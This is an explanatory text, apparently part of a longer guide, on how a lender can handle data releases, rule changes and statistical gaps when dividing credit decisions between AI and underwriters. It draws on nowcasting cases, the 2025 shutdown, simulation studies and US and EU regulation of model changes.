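Software can rank conflicting sources, but someone has to decide which criteria it should use. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that scores sources on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and agreement with other sources. The paper acknowledges that scoring agreement can favour a wrong majority. For example, twenty websites may repeat an old lending limit after the regulator has replaced it in a single notice. Recency can also mislead, because a regulator's draft proposal may be newer than the rule that still binds the lender.

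Someone also has to set the end date that helped the models so much in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment. When a rule changes, a compliance officer may have to decide whether the old rule still covers applications already in progress. She can then record the old rule's end date for each group of files.

People also have to choose which conditions an agent must check and which steps it may not take alone. Zheng and colleagues' check missed five hazards, which shows how much depends on these choices. Other questions require new information rather than judgement. If an applicant's messages suggest that she has changed jobs but don't say where she works now, the agent should mark her income as unresolved, and an underwriter should call her.

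## Preparing for data releases and policy changes

A compliance officer can often enter a rule's end date in advance, because regulators usually announce changes before they take effect. Statistics offices also publish calendars for their figures on jobs, prices and growth, so the lender knows when to expect each one. It can decide beforehand how large a surprise would justify changing the division of work.

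### How much a release should change an estimate

The first official estimate of a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, usually comes out about four weeks after the quarter ends. A nowcast estimates GDP sooner, from monthly figures. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008), in *Nowcasting GDP*, developed a formal method for working out how much each monthly release should change the estimate. The model forecasts the release, and when the real figure comes out,

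new nowcast = old nowcast + weight × (released figure − forecast).

The part in brackets is the surprise, so even a very bad figure changes nothing if the model forecast it exactly. The weight depends on how timely the release is and how informative it is about GDP.

*Just Released* (2016), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives a real example of how a data release changes a nowcast of GDP growth. The bank's model forecast 184,600 new jobs for March 2016, and the official figure was 215,000. The model's weight was 0.000098 percentage points of GDP growth per thousand jobs, so the surprise raised the nowcast by 30.4 × 0.000098 = 0.003 points. At that weight, a surprise of about a million jobs would be needed to move the nowcast by 0.1 points.

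The lender can also decide when to involve people by looking at surprises, meaning how far data releases differ from forecasts. Cameron (2026), in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, reported that US prices rose 0.4% in October 2026, compared with a forecast of 0.3%, and that employers added 165,000 jobs, compared with a forecast of 65,000. To compare these surprises, the lender can divide each by the usual forecast error. If analysts typically miss by 0.1 points on inflation and 75,000 on jobs, the surprises are 1.0 and 1.3 times the usual error. Neither is unusual, so a lender that calls people in at 2.5 times the usual error would carry on as normal.

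### Figures that change after publication

Statisticians revise many figures as more information arrives. A data vintage is a series as it stood on a given date. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Government Shutdowns Affect Subsequent Data Revisions?* (2026) puts the average first revision to US GDP growth at 0.47 percentage points and the second at 0.25. The New York Fed's *Hey, Economist! How Do You Forecast the Present?* (2017) reports a larger average change over a longer period, 1.1 points between the first estimate and the latest one.

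Testing a model on revised data can make it look better than it would have been in use. On January 30, 2009, the official estimate of growth in the previous quarter was an annual rate of −3.8%, but the second estimate, on February 27, was −6.2%. Suppose the lender tests a rule that sends more files to underwriters when growth falls below −5%. On the revised data, the rule appears to respond in January, but it would actually have responded at the end of February, after another month of bad loans.

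Training on revised data causes a related problem. Suppose final growth figures have a standard deviation of 2 points, and first estimates add unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. A model that will receive first estimates should give them only 2² ÷ (2² + 1²) = 80% of the weight it would learn from final figures. The lender can avoid both problems by storing each release with its date, then training and testing the model on the data available at the time.

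A series can also jump because statisticians change what they count. If a statistics office starts to classify delivery drivers as self-employed, the self-employed share might go from 10% to 12%. When the office publishes figures for one month under both definitions, the lender can multiply the older figures by 1.2 to make them comparable. The result is approximate, because the number of drivers may have grown faster than the number of other self-employed workers.

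### The New York Fed's nowcast after the pandemic

The New York Fed began publishing a weekly GDP nowcast in April 2016. The system was fully automatic, and staff didn't correct its estimates. In September 2017, after Hurricane Harvey disrupted factories, the nowcast fell to 1.3%. The bank left the figure unchanged but warned that the model probably overestimated the damage (Sengezer, 2017, *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast plummeted to 1.3% for Q3 of 2017*).

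During the pandemic, the monthly data fluctuated so much that the model became hard to estimate. A warning wasn't enough, so the bank suspended the nowcast in September 2021. Policymakers still had other forecasts. In 2017, the bank's economists were already briefing its president on several, including one based on their own judgement.

The nowcast returned two years later with a new model, described in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023). The model can now treat an extreme figure as a one-off, with noise two to five times the usual size. Suppose the economy and noise each normally account for half the variance in a monthly series, so the model attributes half of any surprise to the economy. If the model estimates that one month's noise is five times the usual size, the noise variance is 25 times as large, and the model attributes only 1/26 of the surprise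 to the economy. The new model also has a separate component for the pandemic, active only from March to September 2020. It reports probability ranges and is estimated on all data since 1985 instead of the latest 15 years.

Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what this model would have produced in 2020. In early May, after the April jobs figures, its nowcast for the second quarter fell to −143.1% at an annual rate, which is impossible because an economy can't shrink by more than 100%. The final nowcast was −36.6%, compared with a first official estimate of −32.9%. Its 68% probability range was only 2.8 points wide and didn't include the official figure. A firm that called in people only when the range was wide would have missed this error.

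The redesign improved accuracy only slightly in calm times. Just before each GDP release from 2006 to 2019, the old model's typical error was about 1.2 points and the new one's was 1.1 (the square roots of the reported mean squared errors). From late 2020 to early 2023, the new model's typical error was 2.8 points. Almuzara and colleagues give no figure for the old model in that period, so we can't conclude from their results that the new one is more accurate during disruption.

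The reconstruction also benefits from hindsight, although it used only the data vintages available each week. Almuzara and colleagues designed the model in 2023, when they knew which months had been abnormal, but nobody in April 2020 could have known to switch the pandemic component off in September.

### The month without statistics

A lapse in funding closed much of the US government from October 1 to November 12, 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collected no survey data on prices for October and cancelled that month's consumer price index (CPI). It also published no October unemployment rate. O'Trakoun (2025) notes in *Phantom Figures* that these were the first gaps in the two monthly series, which go back to 1921 and 1948 respectively.

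The BLS's software still needed October values to calculate November's index. Its algorithm normally fills in a missing price using the price changes of similar items in the same month. With no October prices, it used the last price collected. For rents, that was the April price, because the BLS surveys each home in its sample every six months. The rent index normally rises each month by the sixth root of the six-month change, so if the surveyed rents rose 1.8% since April, the index rises by about 0.3%. Copying the April rents into October made the six-month change zero.

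BLS staff knew that this was unrealistic but didn't override it. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that last-minute judgement could have looked like manipulation. The software had also been built and tested for the existing algorithm, and a new method would have required public consultation.

In May 2026, the BLS economists Bowman and Brown published a paper comparing the official method with four other ways of filling the gap. For March 2026, the official index showed rents up 2.56% over 12 months, while the alternatives showed increases of 2.81% to 3.11%. In April, the BLS surveyed the missing group again and the index caught up, rising 0.49% that month after rising 0.16% in March. An automated system could easily have mistaken this for a surge in rents, but the BLS had announced the effect in advance, and a person who read the notice could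 have told the system to ignore it.

Organisations that relied on the CPI had to choose their own October figure. The US Treasury needed one for bonds whose payments rise with prices, and already had a rule for estimating it. The rule multiplies the latest index by the twelfth root of its ratio to the index 12 months earlier (NISA, *TIPS fallback plan for first ever missed CPI report*). The Treasury announced the result, 325.604, and ruled out replacing it later (*Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities*). For its seasonal adjustments, the BLS used the geometric mean of the September and November values. The table applies three methods to the overall index, using the official values of 324.800 for September and 324.122 for November from TreasuryDirect's *Ref CPI and Index Ratios for January 2026* (2025).

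| Method | October index | Change in October | Change in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat September's value | 324.800 | 0.00% | −0.21% |
| Geometric mean of September and November | 324.461 | −0.10% | −0.10% |
| Treasury's rule | 325.604 | +0.25% | −0.46% |

The Treasury's rule immediately determined what the government owed, which matters more for a bond than accuracy does. Forecasting models have different requirements. The Cleveland Fed filled the gap in its inflation model with the model's own estimates, and its *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach* (2025) warns users that the resulting monthly figures aren't official. If a lender's AI gets inflation data from two providers that used different methods, it could receive conflicting figures for the same month.

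Substitutes for the unemployment rate had weaknesses too. O'Trakoun looked at the share of insured workers claiming unemployment benefits, which has usually moved with the official rate. That share stayed flat at 1.3% in the autumn of 2025 while the official rate rose. It excludes people who have been unemployed too long to claim benefits and many new workers who haven't yet earned them, so it would have falsely reassured a lender to young borrowers.

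GDP nowcasts continued during the shutdown with less data. The Atlanta Fed, another regional central bank, kept running its GDPNow model but skipped updates when it had no new data to add (investingLive, *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Q3 estimate 3.8% vs 3.9% prior*, 2025). In early November, GDPNow put third-quarter growth at 4.0%, while Bank of America had stopped updating its estimate at 2.8% for lack of data (Calculated Risk, *Q3 GDP Tracking*, 2025). The official figure, published later, was 4.3% (4lights, *GDP Nowcast*). GDPNow came closer, but this was a mild test because the quarter had ended before the shutdown began.

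The gap caused trouble again a year later, when the CPI report of November 10, 2026 had no annual inflation rate because there was no October 2025 value to compare with. A program that drops the blank month and counts back 12 entries would compare October 2026 with September 2025. With prices rising 0.3% a month, it would overstate annual inflation by about 0.3 points. EconoTimes' *U.S. Shutdown Leaves Gaps in October 2026 Inflation Comparisons* (2026) described the coming gap three weeks before the release, which left time to fix the program.

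The BLS has said it may adopt a better method for large interruptions. A firm can prepare more quickly by choosing and testing a substitute for each important input before it goes missing.

### When people respond to the rule

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy can fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This argument, now called the Lucas critique, applies to any model trained on past human behaviour, however much data there is.

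The lender uses missed early payments as an early sign of default. When the share of borrowers missing one rose from 8% to 20%, the lender predicted that defaults would rise from 8.6% to 14%. But the extra 12% of borrowers might be able to pay on time and no longer bother because a new law bans late fees. If they still default at a rate of only 5%, the true default rate remains 8.6%. The model would then overestimate defaults by more than half, and only 23% of borrowers who missed a payment would default, instead of 50%.

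Most rule changes have a part that the lender can simply tell the AI and a part that depends on how people respond.

| Change | What the lender can tell the AI | How people may respond |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on self-employed income rises from 20% to 25% | Take-home pay on $5,000 falls from $4,000 to $3,750 | They work less or report less income |
| Ban on late fees | Stop charging them | They pay late when they could pay on time |
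| New document required for each application | Ask for it | Some good applicants give up |

The lender can correct a formula, or the document that the AI retrieves, on the day the rule takes effect, but it can't look up how people will change their behaviour in response. If a large response seems likely, underwriters should review a sample of the affected files until new outcomes arrive. They don't know how the data in the files now relate to outcomes either, but they can ask a borrower why a payment was late. A rule can also change how well the people doing the task perform, as MiFID II did when it weakened analysts' advantage over machines.

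People may respond before a rule takes effect. A borrower who hears in March that a tax will rise in July may bring income forward into the spring. The lender should therefore record both the date a change is announced and the date it takes effect.

### Forecasts during the 2025 tariffs

Importers acted early in this way when the United States was preparing new tariffs. Gold imports had typically been $1 billion to $4 billion a month. According to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow and the Gold Factor* (2025), they reached almost $34 billion in January 2025. GDPNow subtracts imports when it estimates growth, but official GDP leaves out trade in gold held as an investment. This difference had hardly mattered while gold imports were small. On February 28, GDPNow's estimate of first-quarter growth fell from 2.3% to −1.5%.

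The cause was hard to find because two official series defined gold imports differently. The Atlanta Fed's *The Switch Changing Conditions behind New GDPNow Model* (2025) explains that one series classified the gold bars as "finished metal shapes", so its figure for gold imports showed no surge. The other, released later the same morning, counted the bars as gold and averaged $29.1 billion a month for January and February.

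On March 6, staff introduced a version of the model without gold. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* says the bank doesn't change the code while the model is forecasting a quarter and makes no judgmental adjustments to the results. Staff therefore published the new version beside the old one and replaced the old one on April 30. Readers could see both estimates and had no reason to suspect the staff of adjusting the main one to suit their opinions. A lender whose model makes decisions should switch sooner, because a known fault affects more applicants every day.

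The table compares four forecasts with the official estimate of −0.3%, published on April 30. The GDPNow and official figures come from Higgins's *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (2025), and the New York Fed's come from Economist Writing Every Day's *GDPNow* (2025).

| Forecast for the first quarter of 2025 | Growth | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GDPNow, standard version, final | −2.7% | 2.4 points |
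| GDPNow, without gold, final | −1.5% | 1.2 points |
| New York Fed model, mid-April | About 2.6% | 2.9 points |
| Average of professional forecasters, April | Between 0% and 1% | 0.3 to 1.3 points |

Removing gold halved GDPNow's error. The professional forecasters roughly matched or beat the corrected model, even though they answered earlier in April and so had less data.

Most of the remaining error came from inventories. Firms had stockpiled imported goods, especially medicines, but the monthly inventory data showed little of this. Official statisticians added an adjustment based on their own judgement, which GDPNow couldn't predict. The model also had a feature that used the monthly data to anticipate revisions to inventories. In *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times* (Higgins, 2025), GDPNow's creator describes how this feature became "a bug". In June it led the model to expect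 first-quarter inventory growth of $97 billion, when the official figure was $160 billion. Correcting this took about 1.1 points off the second-quarter nowcast.

### A procedure for the day

The procedure below draws on these cases. It assumes the lender's model uses the unemployment rate, but most of it also applies to a new rule.

1. Two weeks before the release, an analyst records its date and time, the forecast, and the inputs and instructions that depend on it. She also chooses a substitute in case the figure doesn't appear, and names a deputy.
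2. Shortly before the release, the software holds only the decisions that the new figure could reverse. Suppose the largest plausible surprise would multiply everyone's odds of default by 1.1. With an approval limit of 12%, only applicants rated between 11.0% and 12% could go from approval to refusal. If they make up 3% of ordinary applications, the lender holds about nine files a day, and the AI decides the rest using the old figure.
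3. The analyst reads the release itself, including the notes on revisions, definitions and missing data. For a new rule, the compliance officer reads the legal text and decides whom it covers and from what date. An AI summary can help them find the relevant passages, but they check those passages in the original.
4. Staff enter the new figure with its date and keep the old one. After a rule change, they update every place that contains the rule, such as formulas, prompts and stored documents. Files already in progress may stay under the old rule.
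5. Before automation resumes, the lender runs last month's applications through the updated system, along with a few invented files whose correct answers it knows. If the odds should have risen by a tenth but approvals fall by half, someone may have entered 5% as 5.
6. The software then releases the held files. If the change may alter behaviour, the lender doubles its audits of the affected group for the next few months.

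The analyst should also check how much of the figure is based on estimates. MNI's *US Macro Review* (2025) reports that for the September 2025 CPI, 40% of the values filled in for missing prices drew on a different category or area, compared with about 10% historically. The CPI figure therefore deserved less weight than usual, although the headline number did not show this.

### The case against pausing

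Pausing can do more harm than misreading a figure, because software can process a release in seconds and in some markets the opportunity is gone before a person finishes the first page. People can also overreact. In April 2025, forecasters surveyed by the Wall Street Journal put the chance of a recession within 12 months at 45% on average, and professional forecasters expected a weak second quarter. Growth that quarter was 3.8%, according to The Capital Spectator's *GDP Stays Strong, But Job Cuts and Shutdown Cloud Q4 Outlook*. A lender that had cut approvals in April might have turned away many good borrowers, although one good quarter doesn't prove that the 45% estimate was wrong.

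GDPNow's estimate had also fallen on May 1, after weak surveys of manufacturers and consumers. It rose the next day, when better figures on jobs and car sales came out. From 2021 to mid-2025, GDPNow's average error twenty days before each GDP release was 0.62 points, compared with 1.12 for the professional forecasters. Higgins attributes some of this accuracy to luck, because the model's errors on different parts of GDP happened to cancel out.

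A short pause costs the lender little compared with a misread release. Holding all ordinary applications for two hours would delay about 75 files. At $2 per file, plus $60 for the analyst's time, the pause would cost $210. If the AI misreads the release and the error adds $12 to the cost of each of the day's 300 applications, the lender loses $3,600. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a 6% chance (210 ÷ 3,600) that the AI will misread the release and the analyst would catch the error. Holding only the files near the approval limit would cost about $65, which lowers the break-even chance to about 2%.

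A trading fund could lose far more than $210 in two hours, so its staff need to do most of their work beforehand. They can decide how the system should respond to surprises of different sizes and limit how much it may trade in the first few minutes. They can also list the results that should stop the system immediately, such as a missing value or an annual growth rate below −100%. Software can check for these before the first order goes out, so people need to step in only when a check fails.

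## Testing an adaptive arrangement before relying on it

An alarm, a second threshold or a pause before a data release can each look worthwhile on its own. Together they require audits, spare staff and extra software, and they are sometimes triggered when nothing has changed. Before relying on them, the lender should check that the whole arrangement costs less than a simpler one.

### What to compare it with

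An adaptive arrangement has to beat AI alone, people alone and the best fixed rule. *HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. A good fixed rule is often the hardest of the three to beat. Wang and Rachev report a 55% saving from their adaptive policy, but they compared it with a poor fixed threshold.

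Suppose a shock doubles the model's error rate on ordinary applications for three months of the year. As before, many of the extra errors fall on 1,000 doubtful files a month, where the error rate rises from 9% to 44%. In normal months, each of these files therefore costs $49 with the model and $52 with an underwriter. The adaptive rule escalates them only after an alarm. The audits that trigger the alarm cost $13,500 a month and take 22 days to detect the shock. The year also includes one two-week false alarm, and each alarm costs $2,000 in handovers. The table gives the year's costs in thousands of dollars, rounded.

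| Arrangement | Errors | Handling and checking | Delay | Audits and handovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4,050 | 432 | 0 | 0 | 4,482 |
| People alone | 2,160 | 3,240 | 216 | 0 | 5,616 |
| Always escalate the doubtful files | 3,225 | 744 | 24 | 0 | 3,993 |
| Escalate them only after an alarm | 3,585 | 503 | 5 | 166 | 4,260 |

The adaptive arrangement costs $222,000 less than AI alone but $267,000 more than a fixed rule of always escalating the doubtful files. The fixed rule wastes $27,000 in the nine normal months, while waiting for the alarm costs $126,000. Even if the lender would have paid for the audits anyway, the fixed rule is still about $105,000 cheaper.

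Whether adapting saves money depends on how often the model is wrong about doubtful files in normal months. If it were wrong on only 6% of them, escalating them would waste $18 per file, and adapting would be about $23,000 cheaper than the fixed rule before audit costs.

A fair test uses data from earlier years to choose the fixed and adaptive rules, and data from later years to compare them. Otherwise the fixed rule benefits from hindsight about the shock, or the adaptive rule from settings that happen to suit it.

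### Replaying the past

In a replay, the lender picks an old date and runs the new arrangement forward day by day, giving it only what was known at the time. If loan outcomes take a year to become known, a replay that starts in January 2020 can train the model only on loans made by January 2019. The economic figures have to be the versions available at the time, without later revisions, and a language model has to be tested on a period after its training data end.

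The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) includes out-of-time testing, which uses data from a different period than the training data, and back-testing, which compares past predictions with what happened.

Most organisations have lived through too few shocks to test a rule well. If the lender tries 20 alarm levels on 2020 and keeps the best, it may just have found the level that suits 2020. It can get more test cases by adding artificial shocks to the replay. To raise tenants' default rate from 8% to 16%, it randomly picks 8.7% of the tenants who repaid and marks them as defaulters, since 8% + 92% × 8.7% = 16%. It should repeat this with smaller and larger rises, sudden and gradual ones, and some that last only a week. It also needs runs without a change, to count false alarms.

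The tests with small and short shocks show when adapting stops being worthwhile. With the costs in the table, the adaptive rule beats AI alone only if shocks last more than about 1.7 months a year.

Artificial shocks test the software better than they test people. The underwriters made their recorded decisions under the old conditions, and nobody knows what they would have decided under the artificial ones. The lender can rerun the replay with several assumed error rates for the underwriters, such as 4%, 8% and 12%, and see whether the best arrangement changes.

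### The decisions nobody made

Even without artificial shocks, the records don't show how the model would have done on the files escalated to underwriters. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of the files it decides, and the underwriters are wrong on 5% of theirs, which are harder. If the model would have been wrong on 12% of the escalated files, escalation cuts the error rate on them by more than half, even though the recorded rates are equal.

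The lender can run the model on escalated files without using its answers, but it can get an underwriter's decision on a file the model handled only by paying her to make one.

To avoid comparing unequal files, the lender randomly assigns half of a group of doubtful files to an underwriter and leaves the other half with the model. The two halves are then alike on average, so a difference in errors reflects who decided. As in its audits, the lender also has to approve a small random share of declined applicants.

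Suppose the model is wrong on 12% of its half and the underwriters on 5% of theirs. That gap of 7 percentage points is above the 5.6 at which underwriters become cheaper. But with 400 files on each side, the margin of error is 3.8 points, so the true gap could be below 5.6. The lender would need about 3,000 files on each side to reduce the margin to 1.4 points. Each file left with the model costs $7 more than it would with an underwriter, so the experiment would cost about $21,000. The lender should limit the experiment to files where either choice is defensible.

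Random assignment also makes later replays more useful. If every file has a 10% chance of going to an underwriter, then of any 1,000 files that a proposed policy would escalate, about 100 have already gone to an underwriter. The result for all 1,000 can be estimated by counting each of those 100 files ten times. If there were five errors among the 100, the estimate is 50 errors, but its standard error is about 22.

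To compare whole policies, including their effect on the queue, the lender can randomly assign each week to one of them and clear the backlog between weeks. Randomly assigning single files doesn't test that effect, because extra escalations under one policy delay files under the other.

In some fields, researchers can compare a person's decision alone, the person's decision with AI, and the AI's own decision on the same case. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a dataset in which 33 clinicians made diagnoses alone and with AI, at least two weeks apart. The dataset also includes the AI's own answers and expert diagnoses. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. With AI, the clinician matched them in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them in 14. The two-case difference between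 the clinician's results could easily be chance, but ordinary hospital records would not have allowed the comparison.

### From parallel running to full use

Next, the lender runs the new policy on live applications without acting on its choices. This can reveal missing data, slow software or far more escalations than the replay predicted. If the old and new policies assign 8,700 of a month's 9,000 files the same way, reviewers can concentrate on the other 300. Running the policies in parallel doesn't show how underwriters would cope with the extra work, because they never receive it.

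The lender could rehearse the change by sending one day's 25 furniture-loan applications to its seven underwriters, who normally complete about 33 files a day between them. It should measure how long they take to start, how many applications they finish and how much their usual queue grows. Including a few invented files with known answers would show whether they make more mistakes when rushed. If they finish only 15 of the 25, the assumed cost of $52 per application is too low. The rehearsal should also include returning the task to the model, and at least one rehearsal should take place while the usual manager is away.

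The lender can then introduce the policy in stages, starting with a random 5% of applications. It should decide beforehand which results would stop the expansion, and keep the old arrangement ready. At an error rate of 6%, the 450 applications in the first month would contain about 27 errors, give or take 10, so the lender could detect a doubling of the error rate but not a rise to 7%. A 5% trial also barely lengthens the underwriters' queue, so overload may not appear until a later stage.

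### HAAS, an adaptive system tested in simulation

HAAS, the system built by Pelechano and colleagues, divides work in software engineering and manufacturing. It chooses among five modes for each piece of work: a person alone, a person with AI assistance, equal sharing, AI with human approval, and AI alone. To describe the work, it scores five features from 0 to 1 and combines them into a measure of suitability for AI:

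0.35 × repetitiveness + 0.25 × technical depth + 0.20 × (1 − creativity) + 0.10 × (1 − ambiguity) + 0.10 × (1 − human interaction).

Writing routine code scores 0.76 and interviewing a client about requirements 0.23.

Fixed rules apply first and can, for example, require a person for safety supervision or forbid the AI to act without approval. Within those limits, a learning program chooses the mode. The main version, LinUCB, predicts each mode's reward from the five features, adds a bonus for modes whose reward is uncertain, and picks the highest total. The reward is weighted 30% on quality, 20% on speed, 10% on cost and 40% on the worker's well-being, which includes fatigue and loss of skill.

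Pelechano and colleagues compared the system with several alternatives in 30 simulated runs for each field. The table shows averages per work cycle, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Software: hours | Quality | Cost | Manufacturing: hours | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 16.6 | 0.505 | €155 | 17.4 | 0.496 | €260 |
| LinUCB without rules | 23.1 | 0.502 | €646 | 24.8 | 0.463 | €589 |
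| LinUCB with moderate rules | 24.0 | 0.458 | €739 | 25.0 | 0.452 | €605 |
| Allocation by suitability for AI | 26.3 | 0.501 | €855 | 26.9 | 0.493 | €660 |
| Random allocation | 29.6 | 0.356 | €1,135 | 29.1 | 0.372 | €772 |
| Person alone | 42.1 | 0.166 | €2,106 | 40.2 | 0.230 | €1,265 |

AI alone was faster, cheaper and slightly better than the adaptive system in both fields. It also had the lowest cost in all eight scenarios that Pelechano and colleagues tried. They acknowledge this and treat the adaptive system's extra cost as necessary to keep people involved.

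However, the simulation leaves out the main reason to accept that drawback. The AI's ability stays constant during a run, so people never have to take over from it after a shock. Loss of skill also hardly matters, because a run lasts only eight cycles. Pelechano and colleagues had built a version of the learner for changing conditions but left it out, since it would have behaved almost the same as the one they used in so few cycles. Because each cycle has four pieces of work and the first three cycles follow a fixed starting rule, the learner itself makes at most 20 choices per run.

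The result for a person alone is misleading too, because one simulated worker does everything and becomes completely exhausted, whereas a real firm would hire a second. The simulation also leaves out queues, false alarms and teams, and its figures for fatigue and skill are assumed rather than measured.

The effect of the fixed rules is uncertain. In manufacturing, moderate rules raised the cost by 3% in the main runs but lowered it by 11% in a separate set of ten. The benchmark meant to choose the best mode with perfect hindsight is also not a reliable upper limit. Pelechano and colleagues measure regret, the reward lost compared with the better of a person alone and AI alone. A perfect choice among all five modes should have no regret, because those two are among the five. Yet the benchmark's regret in software was 4.71, compared with 4.10 for AI alone. The benchmark may have maximised a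 different reward or been run with different random results.

The simulator can calculate regret because it has the results that both the person and the AI would have achieved on every piece of work. A firm that wanted to repeat the comparison with its own staff would need to assign work at random to get this information.

### When employees choose how much to check

A test can also go wrong if the people in it quietly use AI. Suppose a takeover sends files to an underwriter, who pastes them into a language model and accepts its answers. The lender is then paying her for decisions an AI made.

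Huang and colleagues show that this can be a rational choice. In their model, an employee decides how much of her work to give to an AI and how carefully to check its output. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. She weighs the reward for being right against her own effort, while her employer loses more from a mistake and is less burdened by her effort.

In the paper's numerical example, the employee is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Each mistake loses her 14 units and her employer 26. If doing the task herself takes 2.5 units of effort, delegating without checking saves that effort but loses her 10% × 14 = 1.4 units through extra mistakes, so she gains 1.1. The employer gives her effort only 30% weight, so it gains 0.75 from the saved effort and loses 10% × 26 = 2.6 from the extra mistakes, a net loss of 1.85.

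Whether an employee checks the AI's work depends on how good she is at finding its errors. Suppose one employee would find 23% of the errors with full effort and another would find 67%, and that full effort costs each of them 1 unit.

| What the employee does | Correct | Her gain | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Weak checker: delegates, doesn't check | 65% | 1.1 | −1.85 |
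| Strong checker: delegates and checks | 80% | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Both employees act in their own interest, but the same AI helps the employer in one case and harms it in the other. A small change can move all of an employee's work to the AI at once, as it can with whole tasks in Banerjee and colleagues' model.

A better AI can therefore make results worse. Suppose an employee can't find the AI's errors and the task costs her only 1.2 units. If the AI is right 65% of the time, she would lose 0.2 units by delegating, so she works alone and is right 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 67%, she gains 0.08 units by delegating, so she hands over everything and accuracy falls to 67%.

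Huang and colleagues suggest rewarding checks that the employer can observe. In the example, paying the weak checker half a unit for each unit of effort would make her check almost as carefully as she can. Accuracy would rise from 65% to 71%, and the employer's loss would shrink from 1.85 to 1.14. She would still do better work without AI, so the employer should either not give her AI for this kind of task or train her to check first.

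However, the behaviour an employer can observe may not be real checking. If the lender pays for time spent with a file open, underwriters may leave files open without checking them. It would be better to measure whether they recorded their own decision before seeing the AI's, and to have a colleague verify the facts again in a sample of files. The lender should also test whether underwriters check files during rehearsals, by giving them the same AI tools and deadlines they would have in a real takeover.

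### Rules on changing a model in use

Even a well-tested change may need approval. For US banks, the main document is the model risk management guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued on April 17, 2026. It replaced their 2011 guidance and, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models.

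The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It covers statistical models and other AI, but not generative AI or AI agents, and it leaves controls on those two to each bank's own risk management. If the lender were a large bank, the guidance would cover its default model but not the language model that reads applicants' documents.

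Banks generally validate a model before first using it by checking its design, performance and limits. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to object and senior enough to get changes made. This can catch a model trained on misleading records, such as the lender's repayment records for applicants underwriters had hand-picked. But each two-week delay costs the lender $126,000 while the old model's error rate is 12% instead of 6%. Escalating the worst files in the meantime would avoid nearly two-thirds of that cost.

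In urgent cases, the guidance allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the bank monitors it more closely or limits its use. The lender could let a new model decide a small share of applications while the review continues. The guidance also suggests further analysis before a bank uses a model for something new, so giving a model a task that people used to do may take longer than taking a task away from it.

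Medical devices face stricter rules. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 law, it can instead get approval for planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what such a plan should contain for AI:

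- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results each change must achieve;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA issued the current version in August 2025. Its recommendations aren't binding, but the law behind them is. A plan can cover both updates that software makes automatically and updates that people make.

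Suppose a manufacturer expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could allow it to retrain its X-ray model on images from these scanners and release the update if the model still finds at least 90% of tumours. The FDA recommends test data that wasn't used in training and generally comes from different sites. This protects patients from an update that works only in the hospitals that supplied the training data. An unexpected disease that changes how lungs look on an X-ray would be harder to handle. If the necessary change isn't in the plan and could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer has to make a new submission, which could delay the update when doctors need it most. In the meantime, hospitals can send the affected images to radiologists.

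The EU's AI Act requires systems it classifies as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them (Article 14). Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An underwriter who has forgotten how to judge ordinary applications, or has no time to read them, would be a poor choice under that rule.

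These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. The duties apply from August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Organisations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

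The postponement gives providers a reason to avoid changes. A provider that has put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly after that date, the provider has to comply in full, including an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. This keeps providers from replacing an exempt system with a very different one under the same name, but it could also lead them to put off a redesign that a shock has made necessary. A lender that buys its model from such a provider should ask before the deadline which updates the provider would treat as significant and how long an assessment would take.
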